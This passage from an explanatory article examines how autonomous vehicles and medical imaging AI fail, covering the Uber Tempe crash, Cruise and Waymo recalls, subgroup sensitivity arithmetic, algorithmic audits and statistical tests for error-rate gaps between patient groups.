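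Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also deactivated the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated its equipment's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the simulations, the SUV avoided her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 mph the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. But its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, without the delay that Uber had built in.

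### Was it misclassification or design?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. Popular accounts that blame a computer for failing to recognise a pedestrian are therefore incomplete.

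The wrong and unstable labels were misclassification, but most of what followed came from rules that people had chosen: discard an object's history when its label changes, treat unknown objects as static, wait a second before emergency braking, and don't brake hard if a crash is unavoidable. A stable "pedestrian" label would probably have led the software to predict that she was crossing, even under those rules. Different rules could also have saved her with the same labels, because software can detect that an object is moving into the vehicle's lane without identifying it.

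The design deserves more weight because Uber's engineers should have expected the classifier to make some mistakes. Every classifier does, and this one was still in development. The NTSB similarly found that the danger posed by such a system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it.

After the crash, Uber changed how its software combined information from different sensors and made it keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. It also made the software brake, up to the maximum allowed level, to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid. Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the vehicle and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

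Keeping the tracking history directly addresses the failure in Tempe but would not correct every bad prediction. If software gives too much weight to the goal of staying in a lane, it can still predict that an object labelled "bicycle" will turn and follow the traffic.

The Tempe data make it possible to separate four kinds of driving failure:

- **Recognition:** the system misses something or gives it the wrong label.
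- **Memory:** the system discards information that it had and still needs.
- **Prediction:** the system expects an object to move differently from how it does.
- **Response:** the system has enough information about a hazard but takes the wrong action.

All four occurred in Tempe within about five seconds, and each made the next more likely. Later incidents are often simpler.

### An impact classified as the wrong kind

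On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, it said that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs after the impact. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track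 them.

Here the system misclassified the collision as well as a person. But the error became dangerous in much the same way as in Tempe, because a label triggered a rule that is safe only when the label is right. Moving out of traffic makes sense after another car has scraped the side of the vehicle, but it is dangerous when someone may be underneath.

The car had detected the pedestrian before it hit her, so its software might have prevented the dragging with a rule that kept the car still after any impact until it had accounted for everyone it had just been tracking. With this rule, the car would not have needed to classify the impact correctly to avoid dragging her. The rule would sometimes leave an undamaged car blocking a lane, which is also a hazard. Cruise's recall changed the software so that its cars would stay stationary after a collision of this kind.

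### A truck that moved in an unexpected way

Two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023 are a clearer example of failed prediction. A driverless Waymo car hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo (2024) recalled the software after concluding that it had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

The cars had detected the pickup, but it was pointing one way while travelling another. This is unusual, and an object's orientation is normally a good clue to where it will go next. If a human driver had made this mistake, we could infer little about how other drivers would behave. But both Waymo cars ran the same software, so one car's error was likely to recur in any other that met the same scene. A systematic error in a large fleet is therefore serious even when the scene that causes it is rare.

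### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, one of them because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted that July, describes 13 similar earlier incidents. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that closed a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

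The Phoenix incidents were failures of recognition. The filing is less definite about the Bay Area, where the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software did not recognise that the cones marked a closure, it needed better recognition. If it recognised the closure but treated entering it as safer than staying near some other hazard, the fault was in how it prioritised hazards.

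Waymo's fix addressed both possibilities. Between 16 and 29 June, it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to assist a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country. The Straits Times'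 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recalls on 20 November.

Eleven incidents after the remedy show that it was incomplete, but it may still have had some effect. To judge that, regulators would need to know how many closed lanes Waymo's cars encountered before and after the update, because a growing fleet could have more incidents even if each car had become less likely to make the mistake. The lack of injuries is also limited reassurance, since there may simply have been no worker standing in the lane when a car entered it at speed.

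Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car that was performing a traffic break. In a traffic break, police slow down or hold back all the vehicles behind them, usually to protect something further along the road. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. It had probably detected the police car, since it was trying to go round it, but it likely treated the car as slow traffic instead of as an instruction to stay behind. The software could therefore have passed a test that measured only whether it detected the police car.

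Suspending freeway trips removes freeways from the system's operational design domain. This solution is crude, but it works even if nobody has yet established why the software fails. The company also loses trips that its cars would have completed safely.

Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently Waymo's whole fleet, according to Rivers. The earlier construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation system.

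### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the company's filing. An officer signalled to a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction appeared clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstacle.

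The car recognised the officer's signal and at first responded correctly. TecnoAndroid concludes that it kept no memory of the gesture once the officer was out of view. That is the most natural explanation, but the software might instead have stored the instruction and then treated the apparently clear junction as permission to go, which would be a failure of response. In either case, the car should not have taken the officer's disappearance to mean that the order to stop had ended.

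The car's software also apparently did not allow enough for the possibility of a hidden vehicle. A junction can look clear because no vehicle is coming or because something is blocking the view. Human drivers can overlook a hidden vehicle too, which is one reason police direct traffic at complicated junctions.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. TecnoAndroid attributes some of the delay in the case becoming public to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how cars should handle manual traffic signals. Engineers have to decide how long an officer's instruction should last and what counts as evidence that it is over, because an officer may finish directing traffic and walk away. A car that remembered the instruction and waited indefinitely for a new one would then block the junction.

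According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

### Which failures could a perception test have found?

In a typical perception test, developers run recorded sensor data through the software and compare its boxes and labels with ones that people have checked, much as they would test a classifier on labelled X-rays. Testers can measure how often the system misses pedestrians, and whether it misses those of a particular age or skin tone more often. But the test checks only recognition, and several of these failures happened after recognition had succeeded.

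| Failure | Kind | Could a perception test have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: wrong, changing labels | recognition | yes, with similar scenes in the test |
| Tempe: movement discarded | memory | no |
| Tempe: no hard braking | response | no |
| Cruise: wrong type of impact | recognition | only if the test covered collisions |
| Phoenix: towed pickup | prediction | no |
| Phoenix: ramp closure signs | recognition | yes |
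| Bay Area: cones | recognition, response or both | only the recognition part |
| Officer hidden by traffic | probably memory | no |

Even for the Tempe crash, test results would have depended on what testers measured. The system would have done well if they had checked only whether it detected an object where the woman was, because it tracked her for more than five seconds. Checking the label in each frame would have revealed the error, provided that the test recordings included someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night. A check for labels that kept changing, like the monitors Dario and colleagues describe, could have raised a warning without anyone knowing the correct label.

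Finding the memory failure would have required a different test. Testers could have taken a recording of an object moving steadily across the road and changed the object's label partway through without changing its movement. If the software suddenly predicted that the object would stay still, they would have known that it was discarding information it needed. They could have used any moving object, without having to think of a pedestrian with a bicycle.

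Developers can test predictions by comparing where the software expected an object to be after, say, two seconds with where it actually was. One pickup towed backwards would hardly change the average error over thousands of ordinary vehicles, so developers also need to check unusual kinds of movement separately.

Errors in how the software responds are harder to test with recordings. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, everything that follows should look different, but the recording stays the same. Developers therefore use simulations or closed tracks, where the car's actions change what happens next. These tests can find errors that better recognition would not fix and that a test of detection alone would miss. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable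 and slow down without stopping.

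## Why high overall accuracy does not show that a system is safe

Developers of medical and driving models usually test them on labelled cases that they kept out of training. A model that gets 95% of these cases right may still be less accurate in use, and it may be less safe than people who make more mistakes at the same job. Inferring accuracy in use and safety from the test score requires assuming that the test cases resemble those the model will be used on, that their labels are correct, that the errors don't fall mainly on one kind of case, and that every error does about the same amount of harm. Any of these assumptions can be false even when a developer reports the score honestly.

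### Test cases that differ from real ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes five kinds that affect medical models. A hospital may treat different patients from those in the test, or use different scanners. The disease may be rarer there, or look different because patients arrive at an earlier stage. Its doctors may also use different rules for applying the same label. Liu and colleagues compared brain scans from four sites and found that the largest differences between the images reflected where they had been made. A model trained on such scans could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, especially if one site supplied most of the ill patients.

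Most of a program's positive answers can also be wrong when a disease is rarer than it was in the test. Suppose a program finds 90% of tuberculosis cases and correctly clears 80% of people without the disease. If half the people in the test have tuberculosis, 82% of the program's positive answers are right. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have it, only 4% are. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published tests of radiology products and found datasets in which the prevalence of tuberculosis ranged from 0.2% to almost 60%.

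In driving, the mismatch often arises because the recordings leave out some situations. For example, footage from city streets gives developers little evidence about how a detector will handle cones across a freeway lane.

### Labels that hide errors

Suppose a set of test X-rays includes 100 fractures, but the radiologist who labelled the images missed ten faint ones. A model trained on similar labels misses the same ten and five others. It finds 85 of the 90 labelled fractures, so its measured sensitivity is 94%, but its true sensitivity is 85%. If it had found the ten faint fractures, testers would have counted them as false alarms.

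Checking the labels is harder once a model is in use, because hospitals do not routinely confirm the right answer for every patient. Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as registers of adverse events and feedback from staff, and stating its limits clearly. Both sources depend on someone noticing a problem. A label can also accurately record the wrong thing, as when the care management algorithm used medical spending as a proxy for need.

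### How low a subgroup's sensitivity can fall

Even with representative cases and correct labels, an overall figure says little about a small subgroup. Simple arithmetic shows how little. Let S be the overall sensitivity and x the subgroup's share of the true cases. The overall figure is a weighted average:

S = x × (sensitivity in the subgroup) + (1 − x) × (sensitivity in everyone else)

For a given S, the subgroup does worst when the model finds every case outside it, which makes the sensitivity in everyone else equal to 1. Solving for the subgroup's sensitivity then gives the minimum:

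S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero, since a model can't find fewer than none of the cases.

Walston and colleagues applied this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays. The 64 sensitivity values they collected from 27 studies averaged 84%, and women made up an average of 47% of the patients. At these averages, 1,000 people with the disease would include 470 women, and the program would miss 160 people. If all 160 were women, the program would find every man with the disease but only 310 of the 470 women, or 66%.

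The 47% is women's share of all the patients tested, but the formula for sensitivity uses their share of the patients who have the disease. If women were 30% of those patients, the minimum sensitivity for women would be 47%, and if they were 60%, it would be 73%. Their share of all patients is the right figure for accuracy, which counts everyone.

The minimum falls quickly as the subgroup gets smaller:

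| Overall sensitivity | Subgroup is 50% of true cases | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 68% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

In the datasets that recorded race or ethnicity, Asian patients typically made up 14% of patients. If they also made up 14% of the true cases, a product with an overall sensitivity of 84% could miss every case among Asian patients. Overall sensitivity would have to be at least 97.2% to guarantee a sensitivity of at least 80% in a subgroup of that size.

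These are worst cases, not estimates, and Walston and colleagues stress that they are not disputing the published results. Most subgroups will do much better than the minimum. But errors can be heavily concentrated in one subgroup. Liu and colleagues describe a program for detecting hip fractures that was wrong on 2.5% of images overall and on 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints. The overall rate looked so good because abnormal hips made up at most 5% of the images. If they had made up more, their errors alone would have pushed the overall rate above 2.5%.

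Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, found that models tend to do worse on subgroups that are rare, badly labelled or easy to mistake for another category. In one collection of X-rays sorted only into "normal" and "abnormal", metal implants were obvious, but degenerative joint disease was subtle and inconsistently labelled. A model trained on those two categories did significantly worse on the subtle and badly labelled kinds of abnormality.

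### Missing results and small samples

A worst-case formula is unnecessary if the developer publishes the product's sensitivity for each subgroup. Walston and colleagues looked for such results in 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Although 392 studies described their patients by sex, age or race and ethnicity, only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the number of patients in each subgroup and the product's performance on them. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Neither more recent studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

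The review relied on one author's search and covered only radiology. Some companies may have given regulators results they never published. The missing figures are therefore not evidence that the products are biased, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one often cannot check whether it is.

Product documents may not show how accuracy differs between groups of patients. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of 20 AI radiology products on the Japanese market. For tests of the software on its own, no insert gave all three of the patients' age, sex, and nationality or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Three inserts broke down results by scanner manufacturer, but none did so by age, sex or ethnicity.

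Four of these products could not have provided useful subgroup results anyway, because their test sets had only 30 to 64 cases or images. One of the four used 64 images, half of them abnormal. If 16 of the abnormal images had come from women, one extra miss would have lowered the sensitivity for women by about six percentage points.

For tuberculosis programs, Walston and colleagues calculated that a study needs roughly 139 patients with the disease in each subgroup to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, the study needs about 1,400 people of each sex, or 2,800 in total. One study in Lesotho and South Africa with that prevalence had 1,232 people. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in the review, 14 were probably too small to compare the sexes.

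Precise estimates require many patients. With 35 patients who have the disease instead of 139, the margin of error doubles to about ten percentage points. Even with 139 such patients in each group, the margin on the difference between the groups is about seven points, so a study could easily miss a real gap of five.

Researchers need far more data to study rare subgroups if they choose patients at random. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, finding 139 cases in a subgroup that makes up 14% of patients would take about 9,900 people. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend collecting extra cases from the subgroups that matter. This is much cheaper, but developers must know which subgroups those are and be able to find the patients.

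### Errors that do more harm than others

Accuracy and sensitivity count every missed cancer as one error, whether it would have killed the patient in a year or never caused symptoms. Suppose two models each read scans from 1,000 people with cancer, 100 with an aggressive type and 900 with a slow-growing one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing cancers missed | 10 of 900 | 63 of 900 |
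| Aggressive cancers missed | 40 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| All cancers missed | 50 | 70 |
| Overall sensitivity | 95% | 93% |
| Sensitivity for aggressive cancers | 60% | 93% |

Model A has higher overall sensitivity than model B because it finds 53 more slow-growing cancers, but it misses 33 more aggressive ones. Model B is safer if missing an aggressive cancer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as missing a slow-growing one (53 divided by 33). The ratio is likely to be far higher for a cancer that spreads while the patient waits for a diagnosis.

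Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon use a similar example to explain why matching human performance on average isn't enough. In it, doctors and a model both find 95% of cancers, and a dangerous type makes up 5% of all cases. Doctors learn to look especially hard for the dangerous type because they know what happens if they miss it. Training a model only to recognise "cancer" gives that type no extra weight, and the training data contains few examples of it. By the formula above, the model could miss every case of the dangerous type and still find 95% of cancers.

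The same problem can affect patients with a collapsed lung. One model that Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon discuss did much worse on images without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so a missed diagnosis matters most for those without one. In a test of object labels for driving, overlooking a child in the road may count as one error, the same as mistaking a parked van for a parked car.

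Developers can give more serious errors more weight, but someone has to choose the weights, and patients, doctors and hospital managers may disagree about them. Reporting results for the dangerous cases separately lets each group see the trade-off before choosing.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues propose investigating how a system fails instead of relying on a single test score. Their audit adapts a general framework for AI and has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Developers or hospitals can carry it out, preferably together. Liu and colleagues illustrate the audit with the hip fracture program.

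In scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for and what it should improve. The hip program detects fractures near the top of the thigh bone. A positive result leads to admission under an orthopaedic team and, if necessary, more imaging. The hospital hopes to get patients to surgery sooner. The auditors also name any outcomes so serious that they should never happen.

The auditors map a case's path through the system and the hospital to find where errors could arise and who might catch them. They then rank the risks using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method. In the hip audit, they scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity, where 4 meant possible injury or death, and for frequency, where 4 meant several times a day. The full method also includes a score for how easily staff could detect each failure. They left this out because most failures were hard for staff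 to detect, so the scores would have been nearly the same.

The combined score only helps auditors decide what to examine first. Engineers often multiply its parts, which gives a catastrophic failure that happens at most once every six months the same score (4 × 1) as a trivial one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the score as a measure of safety and against setting a cut-off below which a risk is acceptable.

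During artifact collection, the auditors gather test data, earlier evaluations, descriptions of the training data and, if possible, access to the model. They don't usually need its code, since submitting new images and seeing the answers is enough for most purposes. The training data itself is a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on it and still do badly in a hospital.

Testing has three parts. The auditors first look through the false alarms and misses for anything they have in common. They then measure performance in subgroups, including ones defined by the task, such as a type of scanner or a treatment visible in the image. Finally, they change inputs or seek out difficult ones to see what makes the model fail. In the hip audit, abnormal bones kept appearing among the errors. The auditors could not tell from the errors alone how often the model failed on abnormal hips,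 so they labelled every abnormal hip in the dataset, including those the model had read correctly, and found the 50% error rate.

Liu and colleagues caution that a subgroup result like this is only a lead to follow up in a larger sample. Auditors who examine many small subgroups will find some that look bad by chance.

In the reflection stage, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or change the instructions for use. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the model for certain patients or withdraw it. In the hip audit, the auditors recommended watching for false alarms on deformed hips and, if further evidence confirmed the problem, excluding those patients from the program's intended use. Exclusion protects these patients from the program's errors, but it could leave them with slower care than other patients. Liu and colleagues suggest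 agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital will switch the system off, so nobody has to argue about it during a crisis.

The audit addresses the four assumptions more directly than a test score does, but it depends heavily on the auditors. Two teams may rank the same risks differently, and people looking through images will notice only fairly large and visible patterns. Auditors also can't test everything. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon cite a well-known skin cancer dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, whose developers tested their model on only three broad ones. They propose that specialists list the subgroups on which a model is likely to do badly and those in which errors are most dangerous, and that tests be required for any subgroup on both lists. This is a sensible use of limited data, but it can't cover a subgroup that none of the specialists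 has thought of.

### Robotaxis and the case for total harm

Looking for a system's worst failures can make it seem more dangerous than the people it replaces, because nobody has examined their failures as closely. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* makes this case against a Bloomberg article that pointed out that robotaxis make mistakes people would not, such as driving through an active crime scene. It replies that these mistakes must be weighed against the crashes that human drivers cause and robotaxis avoid. If robotaxis sharply reduce total injuries, keeping them off the road because their errors are strange would leave more people hurt.

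The data supports the claim that injuries fall. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. These are the figures for some of the main types of crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
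|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the expected injury figures to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. That adjustment doesn't explain the result, because Waymo also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and it made no such correction for those.

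The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample there was small.

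This is much stronger evidence than a score on a test set. It comes from real streets, doesn't depend on objects being labelled correctly, and counts injuries instead of treating all errors alike. Few medical products have outcome data of this quality. Someone who cares only about total harm should also reject overall accuracy as a measure of safety, since they would prefer model B to model A in the cancer example.

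The comparison applies only to Waymo, though. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other robotaxi companies do not publish the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, since at the US average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve only three or four.

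Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers and vehicles are included. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a robotaxi could beat it partly because it is a newer vehicle. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. Newer equipment therefore accounts for little of the difference. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

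### Who bears the remaining harm

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that automated vehicles must cause less harm overall than human drivers, but that this alone is not enough. In one hypothetical case, road deaths fall by half, but everyone still harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it saved 900 lives overall.

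Waymo's figures weaken this objection somewhat, because injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as for people in cars. As in the sensitivity calculation, the worst case is that all seven of Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes involved the same subgroup. That subgroup would be worse off than with human drivers only if it accounted for fewer than seven, or about 7.5%, of the 93 crashes expected with human drivers. On these counts, no large group of pedestrians has been worse off, but a small one, such as wheelchair users or road workers, could have been. The counts are also low enough that chance could have affected this result.

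Koopman and Widen also worry that one faulty update to a fleet's shared software could cause many crashes before the company withdrew it. Those crashes would barely change a cumulative average. If an update made Waymo's cars ten times as likely to have an injury crash for 5 million miles, they would be almost twice as dangerous as human drivers during that period and have about 30 extra injury crashes. Yet the overall reduction in injury crashes since the service began would fall only from 82% to 79%. IIHS also considers current federal crash reporting too weak for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

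Public acceptance may depend on how people react to individual crashes. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects people to judge each dramatic crash by asking whether a human driver would have done better. That is a poor test of safety by itself, because it ignores the crashes that a human driver would have caused and the robotaxi did not. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), current United Nations and European Union regulations both use human driving as the baseline but leave it unclear how to deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

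The case for judging by total harm is convincing when deciding whether Waymo's cars should replace human drivers on the city streets where the company has measured their record, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways without taking its cars off city streets, so the state could act on the closed-lane incidents and keep most of the safety benefit. A conflict arises only when nobody can fix or avoid the failure without also giving up the benefit, as in Goodall's example. People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether 900 lives saved overall would justify 100 more pedestrian deaths.

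## Comparing error rates between recorded groups

The most direct way to look for a systematic error is to split the test cases by a recorded trait, such as age, sex, scanner type or time of day, and compare how often the model is wrong in each group. Auditors compare miss rates and false-alarm rates (one minus specificity) separately, because a single error rate also depends on what share of each group is ill.

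### How certain is a gap?

Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 ill patients in a small group and 90 of 900 in a large one. The miss rates are 20% and 10%, a gap of 10 percentage points. A different sample of patients would give a somewhat different gap, so the auditor needs a range of plausible values. The standard error of the gap is:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ill patients. The standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.0001), or about 4.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 2 to 18 points. This is good evidence that a gap exists, but its size remains very uncertain.

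Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small group, which contributes 0.0016 of the total variance of 0.0017. Adding thousands of patients to the large group would barely narrow the interval, while doubling the small group would narrow it to between 4 and 16 points.

A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce such a gap. The auditor keeps the model's answers, shuffles the group labels among the 1,000 ill patients and recalculates the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. If group membership makes no difference, the real gap should look like the shuffled ones. In this example, fewer than one shuffle in 100 would put 20 or more misses in the small group. That proportion is the p-value, and researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

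### Forty comparisons

Most audits compare more than one pair of groups. Ten traits and four measures of error make 40 comparisons. Even if the model has no real gaps, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, the auditor has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of reporting at least one gap that doesn't exist, and should expect two on average. In practice the comparisons overlap, because the same patients appear in the age and sex groups, so the exact chance will differ.

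The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, the auditor accepts only p-values below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes the auditor miss many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The auditor sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with 0.0025, and so on up to 0.05. They find the largest p-value below its limit, then accept that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. In the long run, no more than about 5% of the gaps they accept should be false. This method is usually better for a safety audit, because the auditor can check a false lead on new data but may never return to a real gap they missed. With either method, auditors need to choose the comparisons before they see the results.

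### One threshold, two miss rates

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss far more of the ill patients in one of them. In this invented example, every score in group B is 0.2 lower than the matching score in group A, and the threshold is 0.55 for both.

| | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
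| Group B | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.00 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In both groups, the ill patient scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. An auditor who compared only AUROCs would find no gap, although the model misses 20% of ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.35 would give it the same error rates as group A.

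Group B has more misses but fewer false alarms. This is more likely to be because the model gives the whole group lower scores than because the group's images are harder to read, which would normally increase both kinds of error.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found this pattern in medical images. They trained classifiers on three large public collections of chest X-rays, first separately and then on all 707,626 images together. They then measured how often the classifiers gave the label "no finding", meaning no disease, to patients who had a disease. This is the miss rate for disease of any kind.

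Only one collection, MIMIC-CXR, recorded race and type of insurance. On its images, the miss rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had an even higher miss rate. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. Groups with more misses generally had fewer false alarms, so the classifiers labelled these patients healthy too often.

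The pattern differed in a collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the classifier missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. The result for patients over 80 is weak because the test set had only 37 relevant images. The NIH hospital is also unusual because it admits patients on the basis that they have an illness its researchers are studying. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will serve the same groups badly as it did elsewhere.

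The choice of measure can reverse which group appears worse off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often a "no finding" answer was wrong, and this measure tended to favour women and younger people. The reversal happens because illness is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill and the model misses 30 of them, while 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill and it misses 90. The miss rate is 30% for the young and 15% for the old. If the model also correctly clears 800 healthy young patients and 280 healthy older ones, only 4% of its "no finding" answers are wrong for the young, compared with 24% for the old. Both comparisons are correct, but the miss rate matters more if the hospital uses the answer to decide who waits longest, because it measures how often ill patients are missed.

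### Do newer models close the gap?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested classifiers that learned from disease labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned without disease labels by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports. On 666 images, its AUROC was 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for an enlarged central chest, and its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of three radiologists. But its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate at which it wrongly answered "no finding" was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

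Yang and colleagues also tested the model on a Spanish collection and examined 48 findings that it could recognise reasonably well. Miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 points for 31 of them, and those for younger and older adults by more than 20 points for 45. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sex gap above 5 points would often appear by chance when a finding has few images. The largest sex gap, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in 102 images. If half of those came from women, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way, much wider than the interval of 22.5 to 26.0 that Yang and colleagues give.

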